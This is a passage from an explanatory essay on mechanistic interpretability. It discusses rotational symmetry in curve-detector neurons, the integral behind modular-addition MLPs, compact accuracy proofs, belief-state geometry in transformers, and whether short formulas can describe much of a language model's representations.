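Here $x$ is a patch of an image, $f(x)$ is the list of ten neuron responses, and $g$ is a rotation. If the preferred orientations were exactly 36 degrees apart, turning the image by 36 degrees would pass each neuron's response to the next neuron.

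The weights show the same symmetry. If $T$ turns two neurons' preferred orientations by the same angle, the connection between them stays the same:

$$W_{a\to b} = W_{T(a)\to T(b)}.$$

In one example, curve detectors in an earlier layer excite later detectors with the same orientation and inhibit those with the opposite orientation. Each connection is a small spatial pattern of weights that rotates with the two detectors it connects. If each layer had ten detectors at evenly spaced orientations, there would be 100 such patterns. With exact symmetry, ten would be enough, one for each difference in orientation, because the other 90 would be rotated copies.

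This is good evidence for the second premise because nobody built the rotation into the network. Convolutional networks such as InceptionV1 apply the same weights at every position in an image, so a detector works equally well on the left and the right. The architecture has no such sharing across orientations, so training must have produced the rotated copies.

But the copies are not exact. Rotating weights on a square grid by 36 degrees distorts them, and Olah and colleagues found families with missing members and neurons with slightly different connections. They also chose the neurons in their clearest examples for clean weights and even spacing, so those examples don't show how regular a typical family is. The ten neurons in *Curve Detectors* leave two large gaps in their coverage of orientations. *Curve Detectors* attributes these gaps partly to other neurons that detect double curves.

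A neuron's response can also change abruptly despite its smooth tuning curve. In tests with artificial drawings, barely visible changes in orientation or curvature moved the response by several standard deviations. One formula can therefore describe the average responses well but fail on particular images.

In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) tested whether they understood the algorithm by setting the weights of an artificial network by hand. Its curve neurons responded much like the learned ones across a range of orientations and curve sizes. This is stronger evidence than a fitted curve, because the researchers had to turn their explanation into working weights.

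Olah and colleagues also tested the symmetry by training a new network in which half the neurons had to come in sets of 16 rotated copies. It learned counterparts of several families from InceptionV1, including detectors for curves, object boundaries and the direction of fur. The network might not have learned these families, so the result is some evidence for the symmetry. However, the researchers matched the families by inspection, and the untuned network classified images very badly.

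A family of neurons may also show only part of what a network represents. Gorton (2024) applied SAEs to the early layers of InceptionV1 and found that at least some neurons that had resisted interpretation help represent interpretable features. So a gap between curve neurons isn't necessarily a gap in the network's representation of curves. Gurnee and colleagues also credit Gorton with observing ripples, predicted by Olah, in the curve-detector features. These ripples resemble those in Haiku's character-count curve.

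### Neurons as sample points of an integral

The weights in small networks trained on modular addition follow a more precise formula. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) studies one-layer transformers that add numbers modulo 59, so that 58 + 3 gives 2. These networks use a version of the "Pizza" algorithm. They place the numbers $a$ and $b$ on a circle at angles $ka$ and $kb$, where $k$ is a whole multiple of $2\pi/59$, and average the two points.

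The average lies along the angle $k(a+b)/2$, or directly opposite it, at a distance of $|\cos(k(a-b)/2)|$ from the centre. The MLP then has to double this angle to get $k(a+b)$, the position of the answer. Doubling turns a half-turn error into a full turn, so both directions give the same answer. Ziqian Zhong and colleagues had already run every possible input and established that the MLP does this doubling, but that did not explain how.

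In the main network that Yip and colleagues examined, the MLP has 512 neurons and uses four frequencies. One frequency accounts for more than 96% of the variation in the input of most neurons and more than 98% of the variation in most neurons' output weights. Let $s = k(a+b)/2$. Apart from overall scale, a neuron with the input phase $\varphi$ responds as

$$\mathrm{ReLU}\big[\cos(s+\varphi)\big]$$

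and changes the score of answer $c$ in proportion to $\cos(kc+2\varphi)$. The output phase is twice the input phase, and a straight line through the two phases has an R² above 0.99 for the frequency they plot in the main text. One template and one phase per neuron therefore replace a long list of separate input and output weights.

If the phases of the neurons are spread around the circle, their summed output approximates the integral

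$$F = \int_{-\pi}^{\pi}\mathrm{ReLU}\big[\cos(s+\varphi)\big]\cos(kc+2\varphi)\,d\varphi.$$

Each neuron contributes one thin rectangle to the area under the curve. To evaluate the integral, let $\theta = s+\varphi$. The ReLU is zero where the cosine is negative, so only angles from $-\pi/2$ to $\pi/2$ contribute:

$$F = \int_{-\pi/2}^{\pi/2}\cos\theta\,\cos(2\theta+kc-2s)\,d\theta.$$

The second cosine expands into $\cos 2\theta\cos(kc-2s) - \sin 2\theta\sin(kc-2s)$. The sine part contributes nothing, because its values on either side of zero cancel. What remains is

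$$F = \cos(kc-2s)\int_{-\pi/2}^{\pi/2}\cos\theta\cos 2\theta\,d\theta = \tfrac23\cos\big(k(a+b-c)\big).$$

This is largest when $c$ equals $a+b$ modulo 59. The neurons' summed output doubles the angle, though no single neuron does. In Llama's addition, the outputs of the 28 neurons also add up to the right position on each circle, although 28 neurons are far too few to approximate an integral as closely.

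The phases are less regular than would be ideal for the formula. For one frequency, the average gap between neighbouring phases is 0.054 radians, and the standard deviation of the gaps is 0.049. Randomly scattered phases would also give a standard deviation close to the average. The neurons therefore cover the circle unevenly, and many are needed to average out the unevenness.

The first version of the formula also makes a systematic error by predicting that the scores shrink by the factor $|\cos(k(a-b)/2)|$, which would leave almost no signal when $a$ and $b$ are on opposite sides of the circle. A formula without this factor fits the actual scores better, with an R² of 0.98 compared with 0.86.

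Yip and colleagues found the main cause in a weaker second wave in each neuron, usually at twice the first frequency. Apart from its scale, the wave contributes

$$-\tfrac{\pi}{2}\cos\big(k(a-b)\big)\cos\big(k(a+b-c)\big).$$

When the two numbers are on opposite sides of the circle, $\cos(k(a-b))$ is close to −1, so this term supports the right answer where the main rule is weakest. The residual was only a few percent of the variation in most neurons, but it mattered for the behaviour. A small residual in the weights is therefore not enough to establish the third premise.

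### Proving that little is missing

Testing the third premise on every input is reliable, but it doesn't use the explanation. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) propose using the explanation to shorten the check. They prove a general theorem about models of a given type, then run a computation on one model's weights that gives a lower bound on that model's accuracy. They use the amount of compute this second step takes as the length of the proof.

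This method explicitly assumes that the reader already has the weights. The proof starts from them, so its complexity depends on how much work the reader must do to check the claimed behaviour. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends the method for assessing both the accuracy and the simplicity of a mechanistic explanation, regardless of how researchers found the explanation.

Gross and colleagues tested it on 151 small transformers that pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each model has one attention head and no MLP. The head gives a number about 3.4 times as much attention as the next smaller one, then copies the numbers it attends to. The following table compares four ways of proving a bound on the models' accuracy, with rounded figures for the computation each requires. "Unexplained dimensions" is the number of free parameters that remain if the structure the proof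 assumes is correct.

| Proof | Operations | Proven accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% | 1.1 billion |
| Treat the model's separate paths one by one | 34 million | 95.3% | 16,000 |
| Also use the preference for larger numbers | 2 million | 70.2% | 8,000 |
| Also reduce the attention pattern to its main direction | 4 million | 67.5% | 4,000 |

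Using the model's basic structure reduces the computation needed for the proof by a factor of about four million and lowers the proven accuracy by less than five percentage points. The shorter proofs lower it much more. The models are equally accurate in every row, so the lower figures reflect possible errors that the proofs can't rule out.

A proof has to assume the worst case for everything the explanation leaves out. In these models, the main direction of the attention pattern is about 620 times as strong as the next, so a single direction seems to describe the pattern very well. Among proofs that use this simplification, those for models whose attention pattern was closer to a single direction gave tighter bounds at the same length. The relationship was modest, accounting for 41% of the variation in the type of proof where it was clearest.

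Small errors can also accumulate. The attention pattern is a product of several matrices. When Gross and colleagues simplified each matrix separately and assumed that the errors combined in the worst possible way, their error bound was orders of magnitude larger than the true error, too loose for the proof to guarantee anything useful. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up in real networks. If so, a model could follow a simple rule that no short proof can verify, and a typical-case estimate may be a fairer test than a worst-case guarantee.

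Yip and colleagues applied the method to their integral. They split the ReLU into two halves,

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x) = \tfrac12 x + \tfrac12|x|,$$

and bounded the error of the second half, since the first integrates to zero. The function they then have to integrate is

$$h(\varphi) = |\cos(s+\varphi)|\cos(kc+2\varphi),$$

whose slope is never steeper than 2. Inside the rectangle for neuron $i$, the true curve can therefore differ from the rectangle's height by at most $2|\varphi-\varphi_i|$. Adding up these largest possible differences gives

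$$\text{error} \le 2\sum_i\int_{\text{rectangle }i}|\varphi-\varphi_i|\,d\varphi.$$

The right-hand side does not depend on $a$, $b$ or $c$, so a single calculation covers every input and answer. It uses each of the 512 neurons once, while running them on all 3,481 pairs of numbers would take about 1.8 million neuron evaluations. The researchers add a further allowance for output phases that are not exactly double the input phases.

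The errors below are fractions of the average size of the integral, so an explanation that always predicted zero would have an error of 1.

| Frequency | Actual error | Proven upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.05 | 0.70 |
| 18 | 0.03 | 0.49 |
| 21 | 0.05 | 0.54 |
| 22 | 0.03 | 0.48 |

The proven limits are all below 1, so the integral explains something about the MLP without the need to run every input. But the limits are 10 to 16 times the actual errors. The proof assumes the errors in all the rectangles add up, whereas in the network many of them cancel. The researchers could not find a way to account for this cancellation without a lot of computation.

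The limits also apply to only part of the network, leaving out the linear half of the ReLU, the MLP's biases and the paths that bypass the MLP. They therefore support the integral as an account of the main nonlinear step, but don't prove that the whole network adds correctly.

### A curve through any points

A sceptic could reply that none of this requires the features to form a real family, because a smooth curve can pass through any finite set of points. A polynomial curve of degree nine can always pass through ten features in six dimensions. It needs ten coefficients for each dimension, or 60 numbers, which is as many as the coordinates of the ten points. We could also draw a smooth curve through the features in a shuffled order, or through their weights.

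The objection is correct about the bare claim that features lie on a smooth curve, which rules nothing out and doesn't shorten the description of the features. The claim has content only when the curve's formula is much shorter than the list of points, because a short formula can fail on points that researchers didn't use to fit it.

If one rule can replace a family of features, researchers can fit it to some values and predict the features for the others. The helix for numbers in GPT-J passed this test when Kantamneni and Tegmark patched in its predictions for numbers left out of the fit. A polynomial can go through every fitted point and still predict the others badly.

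Good predictions between neighbouring values are weaker evidence of a single rule than they seem, because even in a random drift the midpoint between two neighbours is closer to the missing point than either neighbour is. A better test is to vary the gap between fitted values. Halving the gap cuts the error of a straight-line prediction at the midpoint to about a quarter if the points lie on a smooth curve and the gaps are small, but only to about 71% in a random drift. Predicting values outside the fitted range is an even harder test. The Llama helix, for example, fitted counts up to 150 well but counts up to 300 poorly.

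Predicting weights is a harder test, because a curve fitted to activations doesn't determine how a model uses them. Haiku's boundary heads pass a version of this test, since their weights align count and width directions that the researchers had derived from activations alone. We would have no reason to expect this alignment if the curve were only an artefact of fitting.

The modular addition networks are an even stricter case, because the theory fixes the relation between a neuron's input and output phases. If the output phase were $n$ times the input phase, the summed output could peak only where $kc = nk(a+b)/2$, up to a half turn. Only $n = 2$ gives the right answer for every pair of numbers, so the researchers could not adjust this factor to fit the data.

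Yip and colleagues trained 150 more networks from different random starting points. In 100 of the 151 networks, each neuron had the same main frequency in its input as in its output. In 78 of those 100, the input and output phases also matched with an R² above 0.9 at every main frequency. The formula therefore predicted weights in many networks that were not used to find it. But the researchers checked phases only in the 100 networks that passed the first test, so they established the full pattern in about half of the 151.

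We also have to count the bits needed to describe exceptions, because otherwise we could keep any rule by adding special cases. In the modular addition networks, the second wave has twice the main frequency in about 84% of neurons. Suppose this share holds in a network with 512 neurons and 29 possible frequencies. Listing every neuron's second frequency would take about 2,490 bits. With the doubling rule, we only have to identify the 82 exceptions and list their second frequencies. This takes about 720 bits, so the rule saves about 70% despite its exceptions.

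The same calculation is less favourable for small families. If one of ten curve detectors is missing, it takes only 3.3 bits to say which one. But if a detector has unusual connections, an accurate description has to specify its weights almost from scratch, which takes nearly as many bits as describing it outside the family. Three such detectors out of ten would reduce the saving from 90% to about 60%. A family of seven weekdays can have even fewer exceptions before a list becomes shorter, while a formula for 150 character counts can have many more.

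## How much of a language model could be described this way?

Nobody has measured what share of a language model consists of structures that a short formula could describe. Such formulas can describe more than single ordered quantities, since small transformers can track the probabilities of several hidden possibilities with something close to one short rule. For most of the richer structures found so far, though, researchers know where the values lie but not how the model gets from one to another. Arbitrary facts, such as the capitals of countries, have very little regularity for a formula to describe.

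### The dispute over how common curves are

Bhalla and colleagues call structured geometry "ubiquitous" in model representations and think it is probably the right unit of interpretation. They argue that many real quantities vary continuously, and that text statistics should lead models to represent these quantities as curves or surfaces.

The researchers picked most of their examples because they vary continuously, so we can't use them to estimate how much of what a model represents is continuous. The group of features for scientific uncertainty is better evidence because the researchers found it without labels, but a handful of examples is still too few to estimate that share.

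How the examples were chosen matters a lot here. *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders* displays shapes that took about an hour to select, and describes them as cherry-picked. It also shows the first four features without selection. One of those has words like "global" and "international" on one side and words like "believe" and "feel" on the other, which is hard to interpret as a single quantity.

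Gurnee and colleagues are more cautious. They consider the geometric approach straightforward for known continuous variables but difficult for concepts that are hard to parametrize. Their study reflects this difference, using curves for the character counts and plain features for the semantic steps. They still expect the duality of features and curves to hold for geometric structures in general, so the two teams disagree more about how much researchers can currently describe with geometry than about whether more of it exists.

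Line breaking is also a small part of what a model does. Gurnee and colleagues mention earlier work that sorted the predictions of a 70-million-parameter Pythia model into clusters of similar skills. Predicting newlines in fixed-width text was one of the top 400 clusters.

### Probabilities over hidden states

The strongest evidence for compression beyond a single curve comes from hidden Markov models. A hidden Markov model moves between states that can't be observed and produces a token at each move. One example repeats the pattern 0, 1, random digit. Someone who starts reading in the middle doesn't know which of the three comes next, so each has a probability of 1/3.

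Suppose the first digit is 1. Either it was the fixed 1, in which case a random digit comes next, or it was a random digit that happened to be 1, in which case a 0 comes next. The fixed 1 is twice as likely, so the probabilities are now 2/3 for "random next" and 1/3 for "0 next". If the following digit is 0, they become 1/2 for "0 next" and 1/2 for "1 next". This list of probabilities is the reader's belief state.

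At that point 0 and 1 are equally likely, just as they were at the start. The two belief states still differ, because another 1 would now prove that a random digit comes next, whereas a 1 at the start did not. A good predictor therefore has to keep more information than it needs to predict the next token.

One formula covers every such step. If $\eta$ is the belief state and the next token is $x$, the new belief state is

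$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\,T^{(x)}}{\eta\,T^{(x)}\mathbf{1}},$$

where $T^{(x)}$ lists the probability of each move between states that produces $x$, and the denominator makes the new probabilities add up to 1. With three hidden states, every belief state is a point in a triangle whose corners stand for certainty.

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, trained small transformers on such processes. For one process, Mess3, the possible belief states form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at ever smaller scales. Using linear regression, the researchers found a plane in the 64-dimensional residual stream where the activations formed the same fractal. A regression fitted to 20% of the inputs also worked on the other 80%. When they shuffled the belief states among the inputs, the pattern collapsed to a point.

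In a second process, many distinct belief states predict the same next token. Distances between the transformer's representations matched distances between belief states with an R² of 0.95, compared with 0.31 for distances between next-token predictions. The belief-state geometry appeared only when the researchers combined the activations of all layers.

This is a more impressive compression than the character-count curve. Two numbers specify Mess3, and the update formula then generates the whole fractal. A list of narrow features could only approximate it piece by piece. But Shai and colleagues say that they established where the belief states lie and did not test whether the transformer has a circuit that updates them.

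In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) supply much of the missing rule for small transformers. The exact update formula processes tokens one after another, while attention processes them in parallel. They found that attention heads carry out a partial, parallel version of the update. Equations modified to allow for this predicted the attention patterns, the token embeddings and the vectors that the heads write.

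The text that large language models learn from was not generated by a small hidden process. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether such models can pick up a process from the prompt alone. They gave six open models sequences of 20,000 letters from each of 40 hidden Markov models, 30 of them newly designed. Predictions improved over the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters and then levelled off. After that, linear probes recovered the belief states with a peak R² of 0.83 to 0.99 across models and processes. Patching and steering within the probes' subspace left predictions about as good as normal, but substituting an unrelated belief state made them much worse.

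Large models have a map of belief states that matters for their predictions. The case for the update rule is weaker. Qwen3.5-9B's final predictions were typically about as accurate as those of a simple predictor that looks only at the last three to five letters. Its activations contained more information than its outputs used, but a memory for recent letters could account for much of the behaviour. The researchers also chose processes that the models predict well, and their prompts were unlike ordinary ones because they consisted of 20,000 letters generated by a tiny machine.

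### A mean and a spread

A belief can also be about a continuous quantity. Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Beliefs*, gave Llama-3.2-1B lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution (a bell curve). After about 100 numbers, the model's predictions for the next one closely matched the distribution. The model's activations for distributions with different means formed one curve, and those for distributions with different spreads formed another.

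The researchers then steered the model from a mean of 300 towards a mean of 700, with a standard deviation of 100 at both ends. Halfway along the curve, the model predicted numbers centred near 500 with about the original spread, whereas its predictions halfway along a straight line were far more spread out. An equal blend of the two end distributions would also have a mean of 500, but its standard deviation would be about 224. The narrow prediction is therefore good evidence of an intermediate state rather than a blend, although the researchers had included a mean of 500 when they fitted the curve.

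They also changed the mean abruptly from 300 to 700 partway through a prompt. The predicted mean moved quickly, while the predicted spread widened and took about 300 tokens to settle again. This describes how the model moves across its map, but the researchers didn't identify which components compute each move. They also tested only numbers, and they acknowledge that continuous quantities are harder to define in ordinary language.

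### Graphs, sentences and trees

Some structures have neighbours but no single order, like the grid of unrelated words that Wurgaft and colleagues steered through. Park and colleagues introduced this kind of task in *ICLR* (2025), whose title stands for "in-context learning of representations". They used square grids, rings and hexagonal grids. The prompt was a random walk on the graph, except for the ring, where it listed random pairs of neighbours. The prompts never showed the graph itself, but the model's activations came to reflect its layout.

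*Provable Low-Frequency Bias of In-Context Learning of Representations* (2025) proves, under its assumptions, that the layout follows from a bias towards representations that vary slowly across the graph. This would explain how the map forms, but not how the model chooses the next word.

The steering experiments by Wurgaft and colleagues come closer, because they controlled rows and columns separately. They also tested a nine-by-nine cylinder, where distances between outputs had a correlation of 0.99 with distances along the activation surface, compared with 0.81 for straight-line distances. These results suggest that the model uses a rule such as "move one step in any direction", but steering could also be smooth if the model looked up each word's neighbours separately.

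Even if we know the rule for a grid perfectly, we still have to store which word goes where. A five-by-five grid connects 40 of the 300 possible pairs of words, and specifying 40 arbitrary pairs takes about 166 bits. Knowing that the words form a grid roughly halves this, to the 84 or so bits needed to give each word's position. Those positions are arbitrary because the researchers assigned the words at random.

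Grammar is another case. In "the dog chased the cat", "dog" is the subject of "chased" and "cat" is its object. Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2024), in *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models*, trained a probe that reads such relations from the distance and direction between two words' representations. It recovered the type and direction of the relations, and did nearly twice as well as an earlier probe that used distance alone. The coordinate system occupied a small subspace of the middle layers in many models.

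This is a map, but in one respect it is less compressible than a clock face. Relations such as "subject" and "object" have no order from which we could predict their angles, so we need a key that lists the angle for each one. The saving comes from using the same key for every sentence. As with other probe results, the model may not use these angles at all.

There is even less evidence for hierarchies. Bhalla and colleagues cite examples from models of genomes and from models that combine images and text, and the branching tree they found for map coordinates in Llama may be another. A tree would let a description use inheritance. If 20 facts hold for all dogs, the description can state them once instead of repeating them for each of ten breeds, which replaces 200 entries with 20 facts and ten links. This would work even if there were no meaningful halfway point between a poodle and a beagle.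 But it requires evidence that the model itself passes properties down the tree, and a tree-shaped plot doesn't provide that.

### What a formula cannot shorten

"What month comes after March?" and "What is the capital of France?" both have one-word answers, but related facts help answer only the first. Someone who knows the distances between the other eleven months can work out where a missing one belongs, but knowing that Peru's capital is Lima and Japan's is Tokyo doesn't help with France.

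Specifying the order of twelve months around a cycle takes about 25 bits, and knowing that order is enough to answer all 144 questions of the form "what is $k$ months after this month?" Matching 195 countries with their capitals takes about 1,200 bits, or about six per country, and is enough to answer one question about each. Currencies and national anthems each need a separate list.

A model that stored the location of every country and capital could match them by location, because capitals lie inside their countries. But it would still have to store most of the arbitrary information, as coordinates instead of a list of capitals, because no short formula generates the location of Paris. Storing coordinates can still be worthwhile, since the model can also use them to answer questions about distances and borders.

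A formula would help even less with names and idioms. A first name rarely determines a surname. "Kick the bucket" means to die, and nobody could infer that from similar phrases about kicking or buckets. A probe can separate categories such as cats, dogs, horses and raccoons, but Sarfati and colleagues see no reason why the probe for one should be predictable from the probes for the others. Similarities between animals might still save some bits, but far fewer than a single ordering would.

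Continuity isn't enough either if a structure has many coordinates. Consider a smooth surface described by a cubic polynomial. For each dimension of the space that contains it, the number of coefficients needed for $D$ coordinates is

$$\frac{(D+1)(D+2)(D+3)}{6}.$$

A cubic polynomial has 4 coefficients for a curve and 10 for a sheet, but 286 for ten coordinates and 176,851 for a hundred. A residual stream of 4,096 dimensions needs one polynomial per dimension, so describing a hundred-coordinate structure in it would take over 700 million coefficients, more than the number of weights in Pythia-410m. Calling such a structure a manifold would not make its description any shorter.

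An important exception is when the coordinates are independent of one another. For ten hidden variables with three possible states each, a belief state over all the combinations needs 59,048 dimensions. If the variables are independent given the text so far, two dimensions per variable, or 20 in total, are enough. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) shows that this reduction loses no information under that condition, and proposes that transformers place the separate beliefs in perpendicular subspaces.

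Shai and colleagues expect a full belief state for natural language to need more dimensions than the residual stream has, so a model would have to compress it somehow. The result would be easiest to describe if the model split the belief state into independent parts, but real variables may not separate this way. In Llama-3.2, Sarfati and colleagues could not rebuild the joint surface for mean and spread by adding the curve for the mean to the curve for the spread. So even two coordinates can interact, and a description then has to cover their combinations.

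### Trying to count

The closest thing to a coverage estimate is a search for belief states over three or more possibilities in Gemma-2-9B, reported in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (Levinson, 2026). The search used ordinary web text and no labels. Levinson took an SAE with 16,384 entries, grouped entries whose directions share a small subspace, and checked whether each group's activity formed a triangle or a higher-dimensional equivalent.

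Thirteen groups looked promising. One seemed to track grammatical person and another the type of text, such as instructions or promotion. The groups contain 196 entries between them, at most 1.2% of the dictionary. (Levinson combined the results of two separate groupings, so some entries may appear twice.)

Levinson then tested whether a position within the shape predicted the next token better than the best single entry in the group. Five groups passed on at least one of two sets of samples. They contain at most 86 entries, or 0.5% of the dictionary. None of three randomly assembled control groups passed according to the paper's main text, but one did according to a table caption.

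The test is weaker than it looks because a position within the shape combines information from the whole group, so it could beat any single entry even if the entries merely tile a range. A fairer test would compare the position with all of the group's entries together. The steering results were hard to interpret because most of the real groups scored no higher than the controls. Only the group for grammatical person both passed the prediction test and scored above every control in steering.

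Neither percentage is an estimate of how common manifolds are. The search covered one layer and ignored lines, circles and helices, so the true share could be much higher. Some of the thirteen groups may also be false alarms, which would lower the share of genuine belief states.

A deeper problem with counting dictionary entries is that one curve can take up many of them, as in the allocation model of Michaud and colleagues. Suppose a dictionary has 90 on-off features and ten entries that tile one curve. The curve accounts for 10% of the entries but only one of the 91 things represented. If a larger dictionary used 20 entries for the curve, its share would rise to 18% with no change in the model. The count also omits whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct, and Bhalla and colleagues accepted SAEs that left up to 15% of the variance unexplained.

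It would be better to measure how much of the model's performance the formulas preserve. Researchers could sample features from ordinary text in proportion to their effect on predictions, rather than choosing promising ones, and group those that vary together. For each group, they would fit a short formula on some texts and test it on others. They would then rebuild a layer's activations using only what the formulas generate, with everything else held at its average, and measure the model's prediction error, $E_{\text{formulas}}$. The share covered would be

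$$\frac{E_{\text{average}} - E_{\text{formulas}}}{E_{\text{average}} - E_{\text{intact}}},$$

where $E_{\text{average}}$ is the error when the whole layer is held at its average and $E_{\text{intact}}$ is the normal error. If these were 10 and 3 bits per token and the formulas brought the error down to 8, they would cover 29% of the layer's contribution.

This figure would need two controls. Because features interact, researchers should also run the reverse test, replacing only the grouped features with their formulas and leaving the rest of the layer intact. They should also give a plain list of features the same number of bits as the formulas, because a formula that does no better than an equally long list has saved nothing. Separate results for dates, names, grammar and line breaks would be more informative than one average, which could hide large differences. Until researchers can find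 formulas automatically, any such share would be a lower bound, since a group that seems to have no formula may have one that nobody has found.
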